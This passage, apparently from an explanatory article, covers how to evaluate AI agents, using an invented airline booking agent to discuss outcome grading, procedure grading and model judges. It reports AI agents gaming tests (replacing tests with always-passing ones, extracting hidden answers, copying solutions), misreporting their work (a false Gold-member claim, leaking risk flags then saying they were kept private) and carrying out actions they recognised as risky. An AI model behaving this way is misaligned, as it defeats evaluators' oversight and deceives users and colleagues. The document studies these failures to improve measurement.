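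The airline can guard against most of this by recording "not graded" separately from "failed", and by grading every version of its agent with the same version of the grader. It can also rerun the grader on saved outputs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark of professional tasks, and some recorded passes scored zero. The paper also checked whether the agent had computed its answer, whether it had reported its result truthfully, and whether the score held up over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. Some of the other 65 may still have been deserved, since a pass also failed if the grader could not run on the saved files.

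### Reward hacking as a measurement fault

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. If the booking agent's test machine also holds the file of reference actions, the agent can open the file and copy them. The final database will be correct, but the airline will not learn how the agent handles a refund that nobody has worked out in advance. This is a failure of task validity, like the do-nothing agent's 38%.

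SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent without the password could still replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any task. Agents have used similar shortcuts without anyone asking them to. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The HAL researchers also found agents entering invented values after a script failed.

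In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed HackDetect to find misleading scores in saved runs. It counts a score as misleading only if the test exposed a shortcut, the agent's result depended on that shortcut, and the grader gave credit. If an agent opens a file of answers but doesn't use it, HackDetect does not flag the score. The exception is a fault in the grader itself, such as giving full marks to an empty submission, which makes the score misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

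HackDetect starts from the benchmark's specification and works out what the agent should have done and which information it should not have had. It then searches the trajectory for events that might matter, such as a read of a hidden file, and a language model judges each one. Before accepting a judgement, the software checks that the cited events, files and grader messages exist. Where a score without the shortcut is available for comparison, HackDetect calculates the inflation as

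G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

with both scores between 0 and 1.

The researchers examined 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. In Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Ordinary web searching can spoil the measurement without breaking any rule if the benchmark is meant to test independent reasoning. In AutoLab, which includes optimisation problems, 24 of 36 passing runs (also 67%) were misleading. No other group of runs exceeded 22%, and five had no misleading passes.

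These rates don't show how common reward hacking is in general, because five of the groups contained only runs that the researchers had already picked out as suspicious. HackDetect also missed nine of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones in a check against 53 hand-labelled runs.

The reported inflation of 0.45 to 1.00 comes from only five comparisons, two of them taken from another benchmark's developers. The 1.00 came from an empty submission that received full marks. In another case, agents had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which. The program that generated the data listed causes before their effects, and a method that used this order scored 0.64, compared with 0.02 without the clue. Shao and colleagues show convincingly that a shortcut can account for nearly all of a score, but they don't show how often this happens.

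Cheating also distorts comparisons between agents, because some models do it much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, and Grok had a rate of 78%. The rates may differ on other tasks, but a grader that misses cheating will tend to favour the models that cheat most.

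### How METR scores cheating

METR's time horizon shows how much a headline number can depend on such decisions. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent is likely to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. It does not measure how long the agent itself works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and averages their successful times. The agent gets six runs at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success P on a task that takes a person t hours:

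P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the success probability P falls as the task length t increases, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which P is one half.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at four hours, which is the agent's time horizon. If the evaluator counts some cheating runs as successes, the second figure might rise to 60%. The curve would then be much flatter, and the horizon would jump to about 50 hours, three times the length of the longest task in the test.

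In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
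| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring what the agent achieved by legitimate means. But it may understate what the agent can do, because an agent that cheated might also have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent can get past the grader, which has little to do with software work. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

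METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with that set of tasks. It also reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A reanalysis published in November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time horizons take to double changed by less than 10%, so the trend deserves more confidence than the figure for any single model.

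METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In its full title, the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Where a target state exists

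Despite these faults, outcome grading is still the best first check on the booking agent. A program can compare 200 final databases with their targets in minutes, while a clerk who spends ten minutes on each run would need more than 33 hours and might not apply the same standard throughout.

Mistakes in an outcome grader are unusually easy to correct. If the airline discovers that a target contains the wrong bag fee, it can change one number and regrade every saved run, as Liu did, without paying for new ones. The correction also applies to all future tests.

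An evaluator can also test the grader before any agent runs. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail, except where refusal is correct. A few deliberately wrong solutions, such as a double refund or a payment to the wrong card, should fail too. The evaluator needs to repeat these checks on their own machines. *Veritas* reports that 22 of the 66 Terminal-Bench reference solutions it ran failed their own tests, and attributes the failures to its set-up.

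The method works only where someone can describe the correct result in advance, and this affects which tasks benchmarks include. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, argues that mechanical checks favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate how well agents handle real work. METR's own research partly supports this, as agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it. An evaluator can define the correct flights, refunds and invoices for the booking agent in advance, but not the correct explanation to a passenger who has just lost €300 on a non-refundable ticket.

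## Checking whether the agent followed the rules and asked when it should

In both of these invented runs, a caller asks the booking agent to refund an €80 bag fee to a new card because the old one has expired.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Asks for the booking code and two personal details, and checks them against the passenger's profile | Asks for the booking code |
| Refund | Pays €80 to the new card | Pays €80 to the new card |
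| Final database | Matches the target | Matches the target |
| Outcome score | 1 | 1 |

In run B, the agent sent money to a new card without knowing who was calling. A booking code is weak proof of identity because airlines print it on boarding passes. The refund reached the right person only because the simulated caller happened to be the passenger.

The evaluator could add a task in which an impostor calls and the database should stay unchanged. The agent from run B would then fail on the outcome. This is worth doing for identity checks, but the evaluator would have to build a separate trap for every rule. Procedure grading scores the steps the agent took to reach the result, so it can check many rules in every run.

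### From written rules to a score

Procedure grading starts from the agent's instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduced AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to list the rules in those instructions and in the tool descriptions. The model may list only explicit rules and may not add rules just because they are good practice. For one airline task in τ²-bench, it listed 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its actions.

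The list of extracted rules needs checking. In a small sample from the telecom tasks, nine of ten rules matched the instructions fully, and the tenth lacked a condition. A missing condition can greatly change a rule. If "refunds above €100 need approval" becomes "refunds need approval", the grader will fail every small refund made without approval.

The next step is to translate each rule into events that a grader can look for in the trajectory. For the identity rule, the trajectory must contain an identity check that returned a match for the same passenger before any call that changes a booking or pays out money. For the approval rule, a program adds up all refunds on the booking and looks for a clerk's approval before the payment that takes the total above €100. This would catch the two €80 payments that got past the approval prompt in the first section's run.

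A program can't easily check whether the agent misstated the fare conditions, so a person or a model judge has to compare the agent's messages with the rules. AgentPex uses a model for most of its checks, which costs about two cents and takes about two minutes per trajectory.

The conditions should leave the agent free to choose how it does the task. AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task and penalises departures from it. In one run, an agent cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer had asked, and AgentPex marked it down for not reloading the bookings afterwards. Reloading them is sensible, but the requirement came from the predicted plan. An evaluator should count such departures separately from broken rules.

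The last step is to combine the procedure checks with the outcome score. The strictest method is a gate, which multiplies the outcome score by 1 for each rule the agent kept and by 0 for each rule it broke. Run A keeps its score of 1 and run B drops to 0. A plain average gives too high a score, because an agent that scores 100 on four checks and 0 on the identity check still averages 80. AgentPex uses a weighted average but caps it at the lowest score among the checks it treats as critical.

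Procedure grading can't replace outcome grading, because an agent can follow every rule and still book the wrong flight. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for message rules to tell failed runs from successful ones. A randomly chosen failed run scored lower than a successful one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### How many successes break a rule

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much of a benchmark score survives a gate. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, describes each run along four axes:

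- Utility is whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own standard.
- Efficiency covers time, cost and unnecessary tool calls.
- Interaction quality covers the user's experience, such as whether the agent answered her questions and respected her wishes.
- Procedural integrity is whether the agent's actions and statements agree with the rules and the facts.

Integrity has four parts. The agent's actions must follow the rules, and its statements about the rules must be accurate. It must have done what it claims, and the prices, times and other data it reports must match what its tools returned. A run passes the gate only if it completes the task, meets all four conditions, respects the user's stated wishes and answers their questions. Cao and colleagues call a run that completes the task but fails the gate a *corrupt success*.

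They tested three models on τ-bench, with four runs per task and GPT-5 as the judge.

| Agent | Retail success, before and after the gate | Airline success, before and after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks before the gate was applied, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came out ahead afterwards. The gate affected consistency even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without a breach on only 24%.

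In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It then transferred her to a human colleague, describing her as a Gold member in its summary and asking for an exception. The colleague would have received a false statement that appeared to come from the airline's records. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and changed nothing in the database.

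In another, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the passenger that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. An outcome grader that compares databases can't detect this either, because the mistake exists only in the conversation.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. That is good evidence that the judge was mostly right when it flagged a breach, but it doesn't show how many breaches the judge missed. GPT-5, which had the fewest corrupt successes, also judged its own runs.

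Reading the trajectories also exposed mistakes in the benchmark. In one task, a passenger with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking. The simulated passenger accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking and received full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have failed the task for changing the database.

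### Harmless breaches

Sharma and colleagues found an even higher share of rule-breaking among successful runs. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Most of the violations were trivial, so 83% is too high an estimate of how many successes were unsafe.

Across all of that model's runs, successful or not, AgentPex recorded 723 violations. In 449 of them (62%), the agent sent the customer text and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. The text might announce a cancellation that then fails, but this kind of violation is usually harmless. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, though its answer in the paper's example is correct. Some runs also lost points for remarks such as telling a customer that her itinerary now made more sense.

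The 83% figure gives a run with one such remark the same weight as a run in which the agent pays a stranger. It shows that the agent often departed from its instructions, but it is a poor estimate of how often a company would have reason to worry. The corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues report also vary in severity, from an incomplete explanation of a fare rule to a case in which the agent charged $209 after the customer agreed to pay $69. The researchers acknowledge that their gate ignores severity.

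The AgentPex results don't support treating small breaches as a warning that an agent may ignore important instructions too. Of the three models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini scored best on following the required order of steps, and it never broke the rule against combining text with a tool call. But it was also the only one that skipped a required identity check, which it did seven times. With only three models, all since superseded, the results don't settle whether small breaches predict serious ones, but they show that the more dangerous agent can do better on a count of broken rules.

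AgentPex's severity levels only partly solve the problem. For rules about the order of actions, a violation is severe if the forbidden call succeeded, so a successful cancellation with a sentence of text attached is as severe as a successful payment to an unverified caller.

A better weight is the expected loss from a breach, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The figures here are illustrative.

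| Breach | Chance that it causes a loss | Typical loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays out without an identity check | 0.5% | €400 | €2.00 |
| Pays a €160 refund without the clerk's approval | 1.5% | €160 | €2.40 |
| Tells a passenger the wrong departure time | 25% | €120 | €30.00 |
| Sends text and a tool call together | 0.01% | €10 | €0.001 |

With these weights, seven skipped identity checks count for €14 and 449 combined messages count for 45 cents. The wrong departure time counts for more than everything else, although few people would have put it at the top of a list of safety rules.

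Someone has to estimate the chances, and an evaluator who sets the weights after seeing the results can excuse almost anything. The agent should also carry out some duties, such as an identity check required by law, even if skipping them costs only €2 on average. The airline can make a short list of such rules pass-or-fail, fix the weights for the rest before the test, and publish the unweighted counts as well.

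Weighting also helps the people who read the results. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue if every minor deviation appears beside critical security failures. They suggest that developers distinguish mandatory rules from advice when writing an agent's instructions, which would help both the agent and the grader.

### Attempted and completed harm

Suppose the booking agent tries to refund €5,000 and the payment service rejects the call. The database is unchanged and no money has moved, so an outcome grader detects no problem. The trajectory still contains the attempt, which would have succeeded if the payment service had a higher limit.

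*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) scored intent and completed harm separately on its 492 risky desktop tasks. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether it intended the risky behaviour at any step. A program checked whether the harm occurred, for example whether the agent downloaded a malicious file. Across ten models from 2024 and early 2025, agents showed risky intent in an average of 84.9% of runs and completed the harm in 59.6%.

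The gap varied widely between kinds of risk:

| Risk | Intended | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login pages | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| Harmful social media posts | 87.7% | 21.5% |
| Phishing emails | 95.8% | 41.0% |
| Dangerous system commands | 91.3% | 84.0% |

At least part of the gap probably arose because the models often struggled to operate a desktop and Yang and colleagues limited them to 15 steps. A model that failed to type a password into a fake login page in 2025 may be no safer than one that succeeded, and its successor would probably manage it. Completed harm is the better measure of how much an agent would harm the airline today. Attempts give an early warning of what could happen after an upgrade or the removal of a safeguard.

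Agents can also cause harm unintentionally. Agents that tried to close a pop-up advertisement sometimes missed the small "X" and clicked on the advertisement. A better way of operating the screen might help, but a rule against clicking on advertisements wouldn't.

None of these rates measures how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues ran candidate tasks several times and favoured the ones that often triggered the risk.

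### Noticing a risk and acting on it

An agent may do something dangerous because it didn't notice the danger, or because it noticed and went ahead. These failures need different fixes, so scoring them separately is useful.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three tests built from the same 328 trajectories, each containing a risky action and produced with the tool emulator ToolEmu. In the knowledge test, the model read a general description of the situation and the action, then answered whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it answered the same question about the full trajectory. In the execution test, the researchers cut the trajectory off just before the risky action and let the model continue as the agent.

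The nine models, released between 2023 and early 2025, passed at least 98% of the knowledge tests. On average, they passed 78.2% of the identification tests but only 13.3% of the execution tests. Models recognised deletions and payments as dangerous when asked, but still carried them out.

The design of the tests may have exaggerated this gap. The correct answer to every question in the first two tests was "yes, this is risky", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. In the execution test, only the highest safety score counted as a pass.

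The gap suggested a remedy. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to follow safety guidelines raised its pass rate on the execution test from 18.3% to 55.2%. The rate rose to 79.6% when Tang and colleagues also had a second copy of the model review a general description of each proposed action. The agent remained about as helpful as it was with the guidelines alone.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) is harder for an overcautious model to pass. It also cuts trajectories off at a dangerous moment, but in some situations the agent can do what the user asked while avoiding the risk, and in others it can't. When it can't, it has to do something else, such as ask, suggest an alternative or refuse. In the booking test, for example, the agent can safely refund a verified passenger's original card but can't safely pay an unverified caller's new one.

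Model judges then gave each response three labels. The first records how far the agent's written reasoning recognised the risk, from not at all to predicting the consequences. The second records what the agent did: carry out the request, ask for missing information, ask for confirmation, gather data, propose an alternative or refuse. The third records whether the action was safe.

Shang and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,249 such situations. The leading models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of cases when a safe way existed and in 26.8–40.0% when none did. Other general-purpose models with openly available weights did so in 12.0–21.5% and 57.9–82.6% of cases, respectively. The judges agreed with people on 78.6% of a sample of safety labels, so small differences between models mean little, but all 20 models acted unsafely more often when no safe way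 existed.

Agents most often acted unsafely by carrying out a request without recognising the risk in their reasoning. But in situations with no safe way to comply, about half of the small model Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even when it spelled out the harmful consequences. A model may notice a risk without writing it down, and people agreed less with the judges on the label for risk recognition.

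Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a situation at a time. The most revealing change was removing any chance to review the action before it took effect. Models then acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases (52%) where they had originally acted safely. Increasing the number of people or records affected had this effect in only 14 of 78 such cases (18%).

In one case, models did not send customers' personal data outside the company until the user had authorised such sharing in advance and become unavailable. The user had arguably given permission, but the data were just as sensitive as before. An airline that tests its agent with a clerk on duty should therefore repeat the test with the clerk away.

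### Proceed, ask or refuse

The booking agent can also ask the clerk before it acts. Whether it should depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the action is wrong
- *c*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *L*, the cost of an error that goes through
- *k*, the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the customer's wait

If the agent proceeds, the expected cost is pL. If it asks, the airline pays k, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so the expected cost is k + p(1 − c)L. Asking is cheaper when

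k + p(1 − c)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × c × L > k.

The agent should ask when the probability of an error, times the probability that the reviewer would catch it, times the loss it would cause, exceeds k, the loss from asking. This rule assumes that a caught error causes no loss and that the reviewer never rejects a correct action. If she sometimes does, k should include the expected loss from those rejections.

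In the illustrative figures from the first section, the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and the clerk catches 75% of the errors. If a wrong refund loses the whole amount and a question costs €0.50, asking about a €160 refund prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.75 × €160 = €2.40, so the agent should ask. Asking breaks even at a refund of about €33. The airline's limit of €100 would suit an agent that gets only one refund in 150 wrong.

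A fixed limit also doesn't account for the information available to the agent in each case. If the fare rules are ambiguous and p rises to 10%, the break-even point falls below €7. The airline can estimate p from the agent's stated confidence only if that confidence is well calibrated. Otherwise, it has to use error rates from similar test tasks.

The catch rate matters just as much. If the clerk is tired and catches only 15% of errors, asking about the €160 refund prevents a loss of €0.48, which is less than the question costs. The formula then favours issuing the refund without asking, although the refund is no safer. The airline should improve the review or stop the agent from issuing such refunds. Asking more questions can also lower the catch rate, because people who see too many prompts start to approve them without checking. The cost of a question should therefore include its effect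 on how carefully the clerk reads later ones.

Refusing has a cost too. Suppose a refused passenger has to phone the airline, which costs €8. The agent should choose the cheapest of the three options.

| Request | Chance of error | Proceed | Ask | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12 meal refund | 2% | €0.24 | €0.56 | €8.00 | Proceed |
| €160 fare refund | 2% | €3.20 | €1.30 | €8.00 | Ask |
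| €160 refund, caller fails the identity questions | 60% | €96.00 | €24.50 | €8.00 | Refuse |

In the last case, asking is much better than proceeding, but the clerk would still approve a quarter of the wrong payments. If a rule forbids the payment outright, the agent should refuse without doing this calculation.

An evaluator can test these decisions by labelling each one in advance as proceed, ask or refuse. Two error rates are especially informative. The over-ask rate is the share of actions that the agent asked about but should have just carried out. The under-ask rate is the share that the agent carried out without asking when it should have asked. An agent that always asks will have an under-ask rate of zero, and one that never asks will have an over-ask rate of zero, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

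### A separate model that decides when to ask

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to make this three-way decision for another agent. Before each action, Safety Sentry receives the task, the steps so far, the proposed action and sometimes a note on the user's preferences. It outputs "execute", "ask" or "refuse", with a reason.

For the training data, Chen and colleagues had an agent work on real copies of business software, including a password manager, a ticketing system and a medical records system, and added tasks from existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. This produced 9,203 labelled steps, including 1,436 for testing.

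The model gives each answer a probability. If "refuse" is the most probable, Safety Sentry refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

It lets the action proceed if q is at least a threshold τ, and asks otherwise. A company can raise τ to get more questions or lower it to get fewer, without retraining the model. Changing τ doesn't affect refusals.

At τ = 0.68, Safety Sentry chose the right answer for 91.0% of the test steps.

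| Model | Correct | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest over-ask rate, but its mistakes can still cost more than Safety Sentry's. Suppose the airline handles 1,000 refunds, of which 700 should go straight through and 300 need a question. Each needless question costs €0.50, and each necessary question the agent fails to ask costs €1.90 (the €2.40 it would have saved, minus the €0.50 cost of asking). At the rates in the table, DeepSeek-V3's mistakes would cost about €342 and Safety Sentry's about €46.

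The comparison favours Safety Sentry, which was trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test, while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training data, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to 4.5 (85.4% against 80.8%). On that service, it asked unnecessary questions more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (16.5% of cases against 11.5%) but missed fewer necessary ones (7.7% against 20.5%). Training on a company's own software seems to account for much of the advantage.

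Training also taught the model to take the user's preferences into account. Chen and colleagues tested pairs of cases that were identical except for a note about those preferences, and the note changed the correct answer. For example, one user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while another might have already approved the routine ones. With the note, Safety Sentry was right in 87.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 56.5%.

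The threshold of 0.68 minimises the sum of the over-ask and under-ask rates, which treats both mistakes as equally bad, but they cost the airline different amounts. If q were the true probability that a refund is correct, the rule for asking would give a threshold of 1 − k/(cL), or 0.996 for the €160 refund. But q measures how strongly the model prefers "execute" to "ask", which depends on how the researchers labelled the training data. The airline would therefore have to try several thresholds on its own labelled refunds and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

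## Grading open-ended work with human and model judges

Some work has no target state, and tests can check only part of it. Examples include the booking agent's explanation of a refused refund, a report on last month's complaints, an answer to a research question, and code that a team will maintain for years. Someone has to read and judge this work, and evaluators often give the job to a model judge, a language model used as a grader.

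### Turning a goal into a rubric

In an invented example, a passenger falls ill and asks for a refund on her €300 non-refundable ticket. The airline keeps the fare, but she can reclaim the €45 of airport tax included in the price. The AI agent writes her a kind letter that doesn't mention the €45. If the evaluator asks two graders only whether the letter is good, one may reward its tone and the other may fail it for the omission.

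To write a rubric, the evaluator splits the goal into criteria, gives each a weight, and decides what evidence will show whether the work meets it. The grader then judges the work on each criterion separately.

| Criterion | Weight | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct reason for the refusal | 2 | Fare rules | Yes |
| Says that she can reclaim the airport tax | 3 | Fare rules | No |
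| Gives correct amounts and dates | 2 | Booking record | Yes |
| Promises nothing that the rules don't allow | 2 | Fare rules | Yes |
| Explains any airline jargon | 1 | The letter | Yes |

The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Here it is 7/10, or 70%, which is high for a letter that may cost her €45. The airline can make the tax criterion a condition for passing, as it did with the identity check.

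The grader needs the evidence as well as the letter. A letter that gives the fare as €330 reads as well as one that gives it as €300, and a grader without the booking record can't tell which is correct. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its model judge grading notes for each task and took a majority vote over several runs of the judge. The results agreed closely with a human rater's.

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. A letter could meet all five criteria and still advise a sick passenger to buy another non-refundable ticket for tomorrow, so the grader should also give an overall verdict. If a letter scores 100% but a clerk wouldn't send it, the rubric is missing a criterion.

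### How closely model judges agree with people

Expert graders are expensive, while AgentPex's checks cost cents per run. A desktop agent's run can last hundreds of steps, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that such runs are hard to evaluate because each step depends on the path before it.

In recent tests, strong model judges given narrow criteria agreed with people about 96% of the time. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with human graders on 941 rubric decisions. Two runs of the judge differed from the human verdicts on 3.6% and 3.4% of the decisions, and from each other on 3.3%. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, the model judge and people agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria.

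Agreement was lower on broader questions. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026) matched human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about utility. A smaller judge did equally well on quality but matched only 76% on faithfulness, so an evaluator should check a judge's agreement with humans on each criterion separately. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tests judges on 931 trajectories, warns that misjudging even 10–15% of trajectories can shift agent rankings substantially.

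Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If 96% of letters are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each grader kept the same overall share of passes and fails. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Kappa was about 0.90 in *SkillForgeBench* and 0.89 for the individual criteria in *iPrefBench*.

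Comparing a model judge with human graders shows less about the judge when the humans disagree with each other. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) used a judge to help decide whether a later code change fixed an earlier one. The judge's kappa with people was 0.78, and people's kappa with each other was 0.77. A higher kappa for the judge would be hard to interpret on a question like this.

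Model judges also make systematic errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes three that affect agent trajectories. A judge may prefer the longer of two trajectories even if the extra steps add nothing. It may overlook a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a call with the wrong values, such as a refund of €800 instead of €80. An evaluator can test for these errors by damaging a copy of a correct trajectory in a known way and asking the judge which of the two is better. This needs no human labels, because the evaluator already knows which one is correct.

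Confident language also causes errors. In earlier research cited by Sediqin and colleagues, even the best judge configuration ranked an agent's false claim of success as more suspicious than an honest one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sediqin and colleagues therefore let models label only the evidence and use fixed rules to reach the verdict.

A model judge might also favour models from the company that made it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found no sign of this when a judge checked whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. The judge's net error was 4.1 percentage points for the model from its own company and 3.9 for the other three. But the judge never saw which model had made a recommendation, and checking whether a product exists leaves less room for favouritism than judging the quality of a letter.

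### The Singapore and Korean study

The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes checked a model judge on office work similar to the booking agent's. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine tasks when nobody is attacking them. The institutes designed 12 scenarios, including a refund request and a flight booking. Each institute built its own test software and ran three agents ten times on every scenario, for 360 runs per institute. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs.

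Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, covering correctness and safety. Where possible, the institutes asked the judge about facts, such as whether an email disclosed API keys (passwords that programs use), because judges could disagree about what counts as "sensitive information". The judge read the agent's tool calls as well as its messages. In one run, the agent wrote to a new employee that the staff handbook was attached, and the judge correctly marked the criterion as failed because the tool call that sent the email included no attachment.

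The agents met 74–94% of the correctness criteria and 80–100% of the safety criteria, depending on the agent, the set of scenarios and the institute, but only 15–58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. In one refund run, the agent reminded itself not to reveal the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to her, and then reported that it had kept them private.

People then reviewed a 10% sample of the runs, which contained 408 criteria from each institute. The judge agreed with them on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement was lower when measured over whole runs, because each run has many criteria. Singapore's sample had only three disagreements, but that left 91.7% of runs with agreement on every criterion. Korea's sample had 18 disagreements, enough to affect up to half of its runs.

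Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion after something else had gone wrong. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the sensitive data in them, but it read only the titles. The judge gave it credit for handling the data safely, while the human reviewer correctly marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had never faced the risk. Like the do-nothing agent's 38%, this credit was unearned, and the problem matters most for agents that often fail early. For one agent in Korea's runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria on one set of scenarios did not apply.

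In another run, an agent extracted the wrong data but put it into the right format. The judge and the reviewer disagreed about whether the agent had met the format criterion. The rubric's author should decide in advance how to grade such cases. For instance, if the booking agent never sends its letter, the criteria about amounts and jargon should count as "not applicable".

Baek and colleagues conclude that model judges work well with fine-grained, factual criteria. The high agreement fits this conclusion, but the institutes did not grade the same runs with a coarser rubric, so their results can't show how much the finer criteria helped. They rely on earlier research for that. An evaluator could measure the difference with little effort by having the judge grade 100 saved runs with both kinds of rubric and comparing each set of verdicts with a person's.

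### Correcting the judge's count

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how often an agent fails, if the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong. In this illustrative case, a judge reads 8,000 of the booking agent's conversations and flags 640 of them, or 8%, for misleading a passenger about the fare rules. People label a sample to estimate two properties of the judge:

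- *Sensitivity* is the share of misleading conversations that the judge flags, here 85%.
- *Specificity* is the share of sound conversations that the judge leaves unflagged, here 95%.

The judge flags some conversations correctly and some by mistake, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

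This correction dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. For the booking agent, the correction gives a rate of (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.80 = 3.75%, less than half the flagged rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| Sound | 385 | 7,315 | 7,700 |
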